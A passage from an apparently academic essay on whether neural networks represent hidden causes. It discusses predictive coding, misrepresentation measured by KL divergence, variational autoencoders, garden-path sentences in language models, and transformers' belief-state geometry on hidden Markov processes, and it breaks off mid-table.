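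However, a variable can meet the criterion without being hidden. In the world of the two balls, with perfect light and two looks, "ball A or ball B" meets both conditions exactly, although it is fully observable. Agents with different models could share a natural latent, but they couldn't necessarily be mistaken about it. Natural latents also don't always exist, and the theorem covers only agents who agree in their predictions and divide the world into the same observable parts.

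### Predictive coding

Exact inference becomes impractical as the number of hidden causes grows, because P(x) is a sum over every combination of them. Fifty yes-or-no causes have more than a quadrillion combinations. Predictive coding is a theory of how brains might approximate this inference. Facchin's *Are generative models structural representations?* describes a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below, and the lowest level predicts the input from the senses. The lower level compares the prediction with its own activity and sends the difference, called the prediction error, back up. The higher level then changes its state to reduce the error, and the exchange continues until the hierarchy settles.

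For a single quantity with bell-curve uncertainty, Bayes' rule itself takes the form of a correction by prediction error:

new estimate = m + [πₓ / (πₘ + πₓ)] × (x − m)

Here m is the old estimate and x is the observation. The two πs are their precisions, which are high when uncertainty is low. Suppose a person expects a barking dog at 10 degrees to the right and hears the bark at 20 degrees. If the expectation is three times as precise as the hearing, the estimate moves a quarter of the way toward the observation, to 12.5 degrees.

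Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, illustrate the theory with someone who wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. In the dark, the hypothesis "a figure" predicts the visual input well, so it produces little error. It also leads to the prediction that turning on the light will give a better view. According to the theory, the brain then predicts the bodily sensations of reaching for the light, and the arm moves to make that prediction true. Proponents call this active inference. Once the light is on, "a figure" predicts the input badly, and the brain replaces it with "clothes on a chair".

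The sleeper discovers the mistake without help, as Bickhard demanded. The error units in the salt circuit are modeled on this kind of discovery. But a prediction error is a mismatch between two signals inside the brain, and noisy input can cause one even when the hypothesis is true. A theory of misrepresentation has to explain how prediction error relates to being wrong about the world.

### Measuring misrepresentation

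Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy proposed an explanation in 2018. They hold that a generative model represents the world by sharing its causal structure, and that the content of each state depends on the state's place in the model. To measure misrepresentation, they compare two probability distributions over the hidden causes. One is the exact posterior p, which the brain's own generative model implies given the input. The other is the estimate q at which the brain actually arrives. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

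KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / p(z | x)]

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose somebody glimpses an animal in a field at dusk. Given the glimpse, their model implies a probability of 0.6 for a dog and 0.4 for a sheep, but their quick estimate is 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Kiefer and Hohwy count any divergence above zero as misrepresentation.

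But if the animal is a dog, the hasty estimate gave the truth a probability of 0.9, while the exact posterior gave it only 0.6. The person still reasoned badly, because they drew a stronger conclusion than their own model and evidence supported, and the 0.23 nats reflect that fault.

A more serious problem for the proposal is that the divergence can be zero when the person is wrong. If the estimate is exactly 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is zero, but the animal may be a sheep, in which case the hypothesis the person favours is false. The model itself may also be mistaken. Someone whose model does not include wolves might see a wolf, correctly work out that their model implies "dog" with probability 0.99, and adopt that estimate, and the divergence would again be zero. Both distributions come from the same model, and the world affects the formula only through the input x, so agreement between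 the distributions does not guarantee agreement with the world.

Kiefer and Hohwy recognise this, and say that zero divergence means no misrepresentation only in a relative sense. They add an external measure, which compares the model's posterior with the actual probabilities of causes in the environment. Only an outside observer could calculate it. They expect the internal measure to track the external one over time, because sensory input keeps correcting the model. They concede that two different networks of causes could produce the same sensory input, but think the chance of this is negligible in real cases.

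Locatello and colleagues' theorem makes that hard to accept without further argument, because independent latents have infinitely many such alternatives. A defender could reply that brains start with assumptions that suit the world they live in. That is plausible, but then the assumptions explain part of what the proposal attributes to prediction error.

Kiefer and Hohwy also value the internal measure because the system has access to it. That access is limited. For any estimate q,

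ln P(x) = L + KL(q ‖ p), where L = Σ q(z) ln [P(x, z) / q(z)]

The system can use L without knowing the posterior. P(x) is fixed for a given input, so any increase in L lowers the divergence by the same amount. If the glimpse of the animal had a probability of 0.2, ln P(x) is −1.61 and L is −1.84, and the difference is the earlier 0.23 nats. In a large model, however, the system can't calculate P(x), so it can't distinguish this case from a perfect estimate about a rarer glimpse, one with a probability of 0.16, which would also give an L of −1.84. The system can therefore reduce its misrepresentation without knowing how much is left. Still, if a change in q raises L, the earlier estimate must have been off, and that may be all the error detection Bickhard needs.

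Kiefer and Hohwy apply the same ideas to the disjunction problem. Suppose a system has a single hypothesis, "dog-or-sheep", instead of one for dogs and one for sheep. This hypothesis may explain a glimpse at dusk as well as "sheep" does. But the system will predict worse in the long run if it has to use a single bell curve for the animal's size and actual sizes cluster around one value for dogs and another for sheep. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that "dog-or-sheep" misrepresents even a sheep to some extent, and that no deep difference separates ignorance from structural misrepresentation. Their conclusion seems too strong, because someone who can't tell oaks from birches predicts less well than a botanist but makes no mistake in taking an oak for a tree.

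### Maps, models and structural resemblance

The philosopher William Ramsey challenges anyone who calls an internal state a representation to show that it does the job of one. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, responds with four conditions that a map meets and that something in the brain might meet too:

- structural resemblance: relations among the parts of the vehicle mirror relations among the parts of what it represents
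- action guidance: the vehicle guides what the system does
- decouplability: the system can use the vehicle when the thing it represents is absent
- error detection: the system can find out that the representation is inaccurate

Gładziejewski offers these conditions as jointly sufficient for representation, not as a definition, and suspects that "representation" has no definition. The conditions must be met together. For example, a key must match the shape of its lock to open it, but the key doesn't represent the lock.

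In later work Gładziejewski argued that the generative models of predictive coding satisfy all four. A model's variables correspond to causes in the world, and the links between them correspond to causal relations. The model guides action through active inference, it can be used in imagination when its objects are absent, and its failures show up as prediction error. A large prediction error can result from a faulty model or from the wrong hypothesis within a sound one, just as a traveller may get lost because the map is bad or because they misjudged their position on a good one. The error alone doesn't show which.

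However, one structure can resemble many things. Renaming the salt circuit's units showed that it has the same structure as a circuit for a working lamp, so structure alone can't make it about salt. Kiefer and Hohwy would reply that sensory contact with the world calibrates the model. That seems right, but it gives causal connections a larger role in content than a purely structural theory would.

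Facchin raises a different objection to the claim of resemblance. Gładziejewski treats generative models as graphs, sets of nodes joined by links, and a graph does resemble the causal structure it depicts. But a graph is a mathematical object and can't cause anything, whereas the vehicle of a representation must be physical and affect what the system does. The obvious reply is that the graph describes a physical structure in the brain, which therefore resembles the same causal structure. Facchin accepts that this could work in principle, but points out that the graphs neuroscientists have matched to the cortex depict how messages travel within the brain, not how anything in the world is arranged. This gap in the evidence doesn't prove that the resemblance is missing. In artificial networks, researchers who know the hidden causes behind the training data can look for the resemblance directly.

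Much of what an artificial network has learned is stored in its weights, and each weight helps store many things at once. This is a problem because the relevant kind of resemblance requires parts of the vehicle to correspond one-to-one with parts of the world. If a single part corresponds to both b and c, the representation is accurate when either is present, and the disjunction problem returns. One could look at activations instead, since the patterns for similar faces may lie close together in the space of all possible patterns. Facchin objects that this space is abstract too, because only one pattern occurs at a time, while all the points on a map exist together.

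Facchin grants, though, that a pattern's place in the space might determine what it represents. For the question of whether an activation has content, this concession matters more than the objection. The vehicle could be the single pattern that actually occurs, and its content could depend on how that pattern relates to those the network would produce for other inputs. We would then have to give up the idea that we could identify the content from the vehicle's physical shape at that moment.

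On Facchin's reading, Kiefer and Hohwy avoid abstract graphs by treating the whole brain as the structure that resembles the world, with patterns of activity as its nodes and causal relations between them as its links. Facchin replies that this violates decouplability, because a brain is always in causal contact with the world. But a globe is always in causal contact with the Earth and still represents it. A more reasonable condition would be that the system can use the relevant part of the structure when the thing represented isn't acting on it, as when someone in Europe plans a walk through Tokyo.

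Pain and Mann accept structural resemblance for the models but not for the signals that pass between levels. They turn to Millikan's teleosemantics for these signals because an error signal's job is too specific for resemblance to give it its content. On their account, predictions represent states of affairs, error signals represent the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts, and both have these contents because of their functions. Treating models and signals differently is sensible, since a map and an alarm represent in different ways. But using teleosemantics for error signals makes error detection depend on history, which Bickhard wanted to avoid. Swampman's error signals would not represent any error at first, even though his models would represent the world from the first moment.

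## The argument that feedforward networks do not represent latent features

In predictive coding, errors travel back to the states that made the prediction and change them. The face network of Higgins and colleagues has no such loop. A photograph passes through the encoder once, and the age unit keeps whatever value it gets. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use this network to argue that feedforward networks do not represent latent features. They make the argument in a single paragraph, but with its assumptions spelled out it runs as follows:

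1. A unit represents a latent feature only if the system itself contains a standard by which the unit's activation can be wrong.
2. The system contains such a standard only if it assumes that the feature has hidden properties, which later evidence could contradict.
3. A feedforward network assumes no hidden properties.
4. Therefore, no unit in a feedforward network represents a latent feature. Its units respond only to patterns that are visible in the input.

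The second step is stronger than Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya's claim. They call the assumption of hidden properties "a possible justification" for saying that a state is supposed to indicate something. If there are other justifications, the conclusion does not follow.

### Painted wrinkles

Suppose someone paints wrinkles on a young face and the network classifies the face as old. Anyone who knows the person's age will say the network is wrong. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reply that it made no mistake from its own perspective, because it may have learned to detect only the look of age. Wrinkles are "in plain sight", so on their view the network correctly indicated that wrinkles were present.

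But a wrinkle is a fold in the skin that you could feel with a finger, and a photograph shows only the dark lines that such folds usually cause. Painted wrinkles aren't folds, so if the unit represented wrinkles, it would misrepresent this face too. Anyone who maintains that the network made no mistake has to say that the unit detects a pattern of light and dark in the image. That position is consistent, but it implies that no feedforward vision network represents anything beyond the image.

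The paint could also fool a person who glanced at the photograph, but the person expects other things of someone old, such as stiff joints or memories of distant decades, and may later find them missing. A robot that used the same face network could likewise predict that the lines will stay when it wipes the face, and detect that they come off. The age unit's weights and its response to the photograph would be unchanged, but the unit would now belong to a system that can detect the mistake, so the argument is about networks that work alone.

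Training could supply a standard from outside, and the verdict would then depend on the network. If a classifier learned from photographs labelled with dates of birth, calling the painted face old is the kind of output that training worked to eliminate, so a theory that bases content on training can count it as an error. The face network never had such labels. Its training maximised

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

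where x is the photograph and z the values of the units. The first term is the reward for accurate redrawing. The second keeps the encoder's estimates close to a fixed prior, and the number β sets how much this matters. Neither depends on the person's age, so drawing the painted lines is a success. Even the label "age" came from human raters, whose votes for some units were split between age and hair density.

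Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya would reject the classifier's training as a standard because the training is not part of the system. This is the same dispute about system-detectable error. The example of the painted face doesn't help to settle it, because someone who thinks that training can determine content will say that the classifier got the age wrong.

### What the decoder predicts

The claim that a feedforward network assumes no latent features looks doubtful for the face network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), because its decoder predicts every pixel of the photograph from the values of the units. The difference between the prediction and the photograph is the reconstruction error. If that error could change the value of the age unit, the network would resemble the salt circuit.

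In a standard VAE it can't. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, contrast the usual encoder with one that works in rounds. With λ for the estimate of the latent variables, the two are

standard: λ = f(x)

iterative: λₜ₊₁ = f(λₜ, errorsₜ)

The standard encoder computes its estimate directly from the photograph. Training adjusts its weights to reduce reconstruction error, but afterwards the network can produce the estimate without running the decoder.

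This shortcut can make estimates less accurate. Marino and colleagues trained a small VAE with two latent variables on images of handwritten digits and compared the encoder's estimate for one digit with the best available one. The encoder came close in a single pass, but repeated small corrections came closer. They judged the estimates by L, the quantity that a system can calculate without knowing the exact posterior. The decoder and the prior, both parts of the network, determine L, so a VAE contains a standard that its estimates can fail to meet, even if it assumes nothing hidden. However, as with Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure, an estimate can score well on L and still be wrong about the person's age.

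Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Brain-like variational inference*, built VAEs that have no encoder and rely on the errors instead. In the version with a linear decoder, each round changes the units' internal states u by

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + Φᵀ(x − Φzₜ)

Here z is the units' current output and Φ is the decoder's weights, so Φz is the predicted image and x − Φz is the reconstruction error. Multiplying by Φᵀ sends each pixel's error back to the units that helped predict that pixel. On small patches of natural images, three such models settled after 69 to 95 rounds, and their reconstructions accounted for 82% to 87% of the variation in the pixels. They also combined accuracy and sparse activity better than versions with ordinary encoders, even though those encoders had far more parameters.

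These models revise their estimates while they run, but that would not help them tell whether the lines on the painted face are folds or paint. Suppose the lines in the photograph have a strength of 1, the age unit starts at 0.4, and each round removes half of the error. The unit goes to 0.7, then 0.85, then 0.925, and approaches 1 in both cases. Each round compares the estimate with the same photograph, which looks the same whether the lines are folds or paint.

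If part of a face were covered, a decoder could predict what was hidden. A VAE trained on both covered and uncovered faces might fill in the eyes behind a pair of sunglasses, and a second photograph without the sunglasses could show that the prediction was wrong. The face network was not trained to do this, since its training images were frontal views without beards or headgear. However, its decoder can work without a photograph. Higgins and colleagues used electrode recordings from an earlier study of brain cells in monkeys looking at faces. They estimated the units' values from as few as 12 of these cells, and the decoder produced recognisable versions of faces that were not in its training set. The units can therefore have values that the encoder did not supply, but only because the researchers set them.

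Revision doesn't require a loop. Running the iterative model for 16 rounds gives the same result as a feedforward network with 16 copies of its layers, each of which also receives the photograph. Vafaii and colleagues therefore treat the number of rounds as the model's effective depth. The salt circuit could be unrolled in the same way, with the sight of white grains reaching the early layers and the bland taste reaching only the later ones. It would be odd to say that the circuit represents salt but its unrolled copy doesn't. The relevant question is whether new evidence can arrive after the system has formed an expectation.

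### Garden-path sentences

An autoregressive transformer, a language model that predicts each token from the tokens before it, receives new evidence with each token. The computation at each position runs forward through the layers, but the next token can differ from what the model predicted.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, uses the garden-path sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers tend to take "the deer" as the object of "hunted", until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. The grammatical role of "the deer" is a better candidate for a latent feature than painted lines are, because the first six words don't settle it and a later word can show that the first guess was wrong. However, this role is a feature of the sentence, not of any deer.

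In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for such readings in two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. One of their fragments was "After the politician signed the bill", which can continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if the bill begins a new clause. Using sparse autoencoders, they found internal directions in Pythia that were active on subjects, objects and the ends of clauses.

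Pythia gave the comma a higher probability than "was" for fragments of this kind. Hanna and Mueller then turned the subject directions up and the object directions off at the last noun, and made the clause seem to end at the verb. This made "was" more probable than the comma, while changing an equal number of random directions had no effect. So these directions help produce the model's next-token prediction. Directions for both readings were active at once, which suggests that the model gave more weight to one reading without excluding the other. The account is incomplete, because the directions they identified did not accurately reproduce the full model's behaviour.

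It is harder to tell whether the model revises its reading. By the time it processes "ran", it has already computed the vectors at "the deer", and later words cannot change them. The vectors at "ran" and afterwards can encode the corrected reading. Ding tested which of these vectors affect later text, using 24 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. The test added a new fragment after the garden-path sentence, such as "While the nurse washed", and measured how strongly the model preferred "the baby" as the object of "washed" over "the baby" as the start of a new clause. Comparison sentences controlled for the missing comma and the choice of verb.

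The garden-path sentence raised this preference about three quarters as much as a sentence in which the man actually hunted the deer. To locate the source, Ding replaced the vectors at "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted", where the deer is the subject from the start. This left an average of 37% of the effect across nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the vectors for "ran into the woods" left the whole effect. The abandoned reading therefore stays in the context, and the model continues to use it.

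The later vectors do respond to the surprise. In 21 of 22 models, the more unexpected the revealing verb in a garden-path sentence, the less that sentence led the model to expect an object in the next one. When Ding kept the openings fixed and varied only the continuations, the relation held in three of five models. As with the error signals in the salt circuit, the size of the mismatch affects later processing. But the experiment doesn't identify any state that encodes the mismatch, and a surprising word could have this effect without such a state.

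Old statements also continue to affect predictions after explicit corrections. In one test, the text said "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, predictions leaned more towards Thursday after this text than after one that had mentioned Thursday as the day of a dinner. In six of the models, the effect came through later positions, including the correction itself, so even vectors that a model computes after a correction can carry the old value.

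People show the same kind of persistence, so it would be too strict to conclude that the models don't revise. In an experiment that Ding describes, people completed fragments with an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma. But people can also go back and reread the words. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* cites an eye-tracking study in which language models' predictions accounted for the difficulty of garden-path sentences when readers didn't go back, but greatly underestimated how often they did. A transformer can process "the deer" again only if the words reappear later in the text, for instance when the model repeats the sentence in its written reasoning.

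A more serious doubt is whether the model has a single reading to revise. Someone who takes white grains for salt expects them to taste salty, cause thirst and preserve meat, all because of that one belief. A model that takes the deer as the object of "hunted" should likewise use that reading to predict the next word, process later sentences and answer the question "Did the man hunt the deer?" Hanna and Mueller found that Gemma answered about 71% of such questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the directions behind its answers barely overlapped with those behind its next-word predictions. Changing the subject and object directions hardly affected the answers, and many of the directions that did affect them simply favoured "Yes" or "No".

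Sparse autoencoders may have missed something. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that they treat each position in a text as independent of the others, although the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variation in a position's vector. When they split each vector into a predictable part and a new part, the predictable part captured the structure of garden-path sentences, which sparse autoencoders had trouble capturing. But Ding found a similar separation without sparse autoencoders. The sentences that models most often misread when answering questions were not the ones that most affected later text. "The object reading" may therefore refer to several separate expectations, which would make it less like the inferred salt than the next-word results suggest.

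### Four systems compared

A recurrent agent carries a state from one moment to the next and can overwrite it. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) explains that iterative inference extends to sequences, where the system predicts what comes next and then corrects its estimate. The Kalman filter uses the same scheme to track a moving object from noisy measurements. An agent can also act to get the evidence it needs, as the robot does when it wipes the painted face. But recurrence isn't enough by itself for an agent to represent latent features, because an agent that can only look once at a red or green ball would have nothing hidden to predict.

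The table describes each system as it runs after training.

| System | Predicts hidden properties | Receives evidence on them | Revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Only as an output, such as an age in years | No | No |
| Variational autoencoder | Usually not: the decoder predicts pixels that the encoder has already received | No: it has only the same photograph | Not with a standard encoder, but yes with iterative inference |
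| Autoregressive transformer | Yes, for features of the text such as the role of "the deer" | Yes, from later tokens | Partly: later vectors can encode the correction, but earlier ones stay the same and still have effects |
| Recurrent agent | Yes, if it has learned what further observations or actions should reveal | Yes, and it may be able to seek more | Yes, if errors can change the state it carries forward |

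## Belief states: how transformers track hidden variables

Nobody can calculate exactly how strongly a reader of a garden-path sentence should favour each role for "the deer" at each word. Some researchers therefore generate text from a simple process whose hidden states they know. At every point in the text, they can calculate the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. They train a transformer on the text alone and then check whether its activations contain the same probabilities. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't presuppose that the network believes anything.

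### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model is a latent variable model of a process that unfolds over time. At each step, the process emits a token and either moves to a new hidden state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

For each token x, a matrix Tₓ holds the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j:

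Tₓ(i, j) = P(x, j | i)

The observer's belief state η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When the observer sees x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The top line weighs every route by which the process could have emitted x and ended up in each state. The bottom line is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one. This is Bayes' rule with an extra step, because the hidden state may have moved.

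Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the rule with the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden states are "zero next", "one next" and "random next". An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of them a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1:

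- "zero next" could not have produced it, so this route has probability 1/3 × 0 = 0
- "one next" always produces it, so this route has probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and the process is now at "random next"
- "random next" produces it half the time, so this route has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the process is now at "zero next"

The total is 1/2, and dividing by it gives 2/3 for "random next" and 1/3 for "zero next". If the second token is also a 1, the process must have been at "random next", since "zero next" can't produce a 1. It is therefore now at "zero next", and from then on the observer always knows which state it is in.

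Two histories can lead to different belief states but the same prediction for the next token. After the tokens 0, 1, the process is certain to be at "random next". After 1, 0, it is equally likely to be at "zero next" or "one next". In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, while in the second it is 1 with probability 3/4.

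### A fractal in the residual stream

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token matched to the resulting state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

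After a long run of As, an observer should be 99% sure that the process is in A's state. A single B lowers this probability to 57% and raises the probability of B's state to 40%, since the B could be a stray token or the first sign of a change of state. A second B raises the probability of B's state to 88%. If the process moved at the first B, the observer favoured a false hypothesis for one step, until the second B corrected it. The agent that gets only one look at a red or green ball could never be corrected this way.

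Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point to a new position that depends on its previous one. Seeing an A, for example, maps the whole triangle into a smaller region near A's corner. Because every token shrinks the triangle in a similar way, the points that an observer can reach form a fractal, with small copies of the pattern inside larger ones.

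Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. For every possible input they calculated the correct belief state b and recorded the activation vector a after the last layer. Linear regression then gave them the best map of the form

b ≈ Wa + c

On the plane that this map picks out, the activations formed nearly the same fractal as the correct beliefs.

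Shai and colleagues tested whether a regression on 64 numbers could produce the fractal regardless of the inputs. They gave each sequence the belief state of some other sequence, which left the target fractal intact but broke its connection with the inputs. The regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. The original map also worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The fractal appeared gradually during the transformer's training.

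These controls show that the activations are systematically related to the beliefs. They reveal less about what the network learned, because the tokens determine the belief, and a regression may recover it from anything that preserves the recent tokens. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and tokens of varying ambiguity. Regression recovered the beliefs with an R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777, from the clearest tokens to the most ambiguous. But regression did about as well on a transformer with random weights, and as well or better on a plain list of the last four tokens. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, however, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found much higher errors for random networks than for trained ones on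 Mess3, so training does produce the fractal there.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same trained Mess3 network actually uses the plane. They shifted its activations so that the decoded belief moved to another part of the triangle. If the network used the plane, its next-token probabilities should have changed to match the new belief, but they hardly changed. The regression had put more than 90% of its weight on a single direction along which the activations barely vary and which has almost no effect on the output.

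A regression with a penalty on large weights did better. Moving the activations along the plane it found changed the network's predictions mostly as the new beliefs required. This plane was also within 29 degrees of one that Emneby and colleagues found by searching directly for effects on the output, whereas the plain regression's plane was nearly perpendicular to theirs. The network therefore seems to use something like a belief state. On the penalized regression's plane, though, the triangle is visibly distorted, and the decoding error is about 40 times larger. This distorted triangle is a better candidate for the vehicle than the near-perfect fractal, which shows what a regression can recover from the activations.

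### Beyond the next token

For Mess3, similar beliefs go with similar next-token predictions, so the triangle might encode only the predictions. In the Random-Random-XOR process, different beliefs can give the same next-token prediction. The process emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first random bit, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever that bit was, but the bit still affects the token after next. The process has five hidden states, and an observer who starts at an unknown point can pass through 36 different belief states.

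Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on this process and measured the distances between the belief states that the regression decoded from its activations. These distances fitted the distances between the correct beliefs well (R² 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² 0.31). The first R² is high partly because the regression was trained to output the correct beliefs. More importantly, the regression could succeed only if the activations distinguish histories that have the same next-token prediction, even though the network was trained only to predict the next token.

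Shai and colleagues found the whole belief state only when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector; no single layer contained it. This makes sense because the last layer is used only to predict the next token, so it can drop information that doesn't affect that prediction. But the finding means that the vehicle of this belief, if there is one, is larger than a unit, a direction or even a layer.

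A transformer doesn't have to encode beliefs in this way. A recurrent network has to carry forward everything it will need later, but a transformer can look back at any earlier token. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly without linearly encoding the beliefs.

### How attention approximates the update

The update rule calculates each belief from the one before. A transformer processes all the positions in parallel and has a fixed number of layers, so it can't apply the rule once per token over a long text. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a transformer with a single layer does instead when it learns Mess3. Attention approximately computes

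π + Σₛ [P(state now | token at position s) − π]

where π is the belief before any tokens have arrived. Each earlier token pushes the vector towards one corner of the triangle, and attention adds up the pushes. They weaken with distance, because the process may have moved since the token appeared. In one of the networks, each extra step back reduced a token's influence to 55% of what it would otherwise have been.

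This sum treats each token as evidence whose meaning doesn't depend on the other tokens. The activations after attention therefore form a fractal that differs from the correct one. The MLP then moves them to roughly the right places.

In such a network, attention reads the embeddings of earlier tokens but never the beliefs that the network computed at earlier positions. When a second B overturns the expectation of A's state, the network computes a new belief from the whole text, including the new token, rather than correcting its previous one. The new belief is close to the one an observer would reach by revising, so the difference matters only if representation requires an error to act on the state that was wrong. Bickhard's account and the salt circuit both suggest that it does. In deeper transformers, later layers could read the beliefs computed at earlier positions, so whether those networks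 correct their earlier beliefs is an open question.

### One joint belief or several separate ones

The world usually contains more than one hidden variable. Suppose a system must track the contents of a jar and the weather, with three possibilities for each. A joint representation assigns a probability to each of the nine combinations, which takes eight numbers because the nine probabilities sum to one. A factored representation keeps a separate belief about each variable and takes only four numbers, two for each variable. If the jar's contents and the weather are independent, multiplying the separate beliefs gives the joint one, so factoring loses no information.

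The number of dimensions saved by factoring grows quickly with the number of parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions, so a joint representation would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one 5 × 2 = 10. They encoded each combination of the five outputs as a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so individual tokens don't show that they have five parts.

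After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the 242 of a full joint representation, but larger networks with up to 480 dimensions also tended toward the factored form. To locate the beliefs about each process, the researchers varied that process's outputs while holding the other four fixed. Each process had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the others.

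They then made factored predictions less accurate by sometimes replacing the token with a random one. Each token now reflects either all five processes or none, and the observer doesn't know which. The beliefs about the processes therefore depend on each other, and five separate beliefs can't represent that dependence. Even so, networks at every noise level first settled into about 10 dimensions. With heavy noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better, but with 20% random tokens they stayed close to the factored form. Training therefore seems to favour separate beliefs even where these make the predictions worse.

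This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find one vehicle for each hidden structure. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns single observations of independent variables, because a sequence also shows how each hidden variable changes over time. But the separation is between subspaces, and within a subspace no unit or direction has to represent one particular hidden state.

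In language models trained on ordinary text, the separation is rougher. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, gave ten such models documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. From the activations at the end of a sentence, a decoder could estimate how long ago the language and the topic had each last changed. Removing the plane for the language timer cut the decoder's above-chance accuracy on that timer by 84%, while removing the topic timer's plane cut it by 1.6%. However, the planes were far from perpendicular, and shifting activations from one value of the language timer to another had no consistent effect on how the models continued the text. These timers are also barely hidden, since a reader can work them out by counting sentences.

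### Uncertainty about a list of numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B, a language model that had not been trained on the process they used to generate prompts. Each prompt was a list of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve with a given mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve. The model's activations for different means lay along a curved path, as did those for different standard deviations.

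The geometry of beliefs gives a reason to expect this curvature, even though the Mess3 triangle is flat. In the triangle, the midpoint between two corners represents an even split between two states. An even split between a mean of 300 and a mean of 700 is different from a mean of 500. If the standard deviation is 100 in each case, the split gives predictions with a standard deviation of about 224. So if activations encode beliefs as they do in the triangle, "500" has to lie off the straight line from "300" to "700". Sarfati and colleagues did find that pushing activations along the straight line made the predictions too wide.

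They also tested what happens when the world changes. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300, the following ones had a mean of 700, and the standard deviation was 100 throughout. The mean of the model's predictions quickly moved to 700. Their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this phase as uncertainty about what the data represent. That is plausible, but a model can make wide predictions for two reasons:

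variance of the prediction = expected scatter of the numbers + uncertainty about their mean

A model that was sure of the mean but expected more scattered numbers could produce the same output, so the width of the prediction alone isn't enough to determine what the model has inferred about the process.

Llama's behaviour also shows that there may be no single correct belief to compare a network with. An ideal observer who assumes that one fixed bell curve produced all the numbers should average over the whole list, and would still expect a mean of only about 336 a hundred numbers after the switch. Llama adapted much faster, which is poor reasoning by that standard, but an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly. When the series switched back and forth several times, Llama's transitions became faster, which fits the second kind of observer better. In the Mess3 experiments,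 the researchers could calculate the right belief because they knew the process that generated the network's training data. With a model trained on ordinary text, they have to guess which assumptions it brings to the task.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, combined a known hidden process with realistic language. A "teacher" model, Gemma-2-2B, generated about 400,000 short documents. At every token, Jerpelea added one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder to the teacher's residual stream, which slightly changed its word choice. A hidden Markov chain determined which direction was added. The chain stayed in the same state 95% of the time and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states on a ring.

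Jerpelea then trained a smaller "student" transformer with 110 million parameters on the text from scratch. To find the best possible tracking of the hidden state, Jerpelea calculated the beliefs of an optimal observer who knows the ring and what the teacher would generate in each state. The student was not given this information. Jerpelea also trained two more students as controls, one on text without steering and the other on text in which the hidden state could jump to any of the other seven states.

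| Reader of the ring text | Fit to the optimal beliefs (R²) | Accuracy in identifying the active state |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the ring text | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Student trained on text with jumps to any state | 0.41 | 0.52 |
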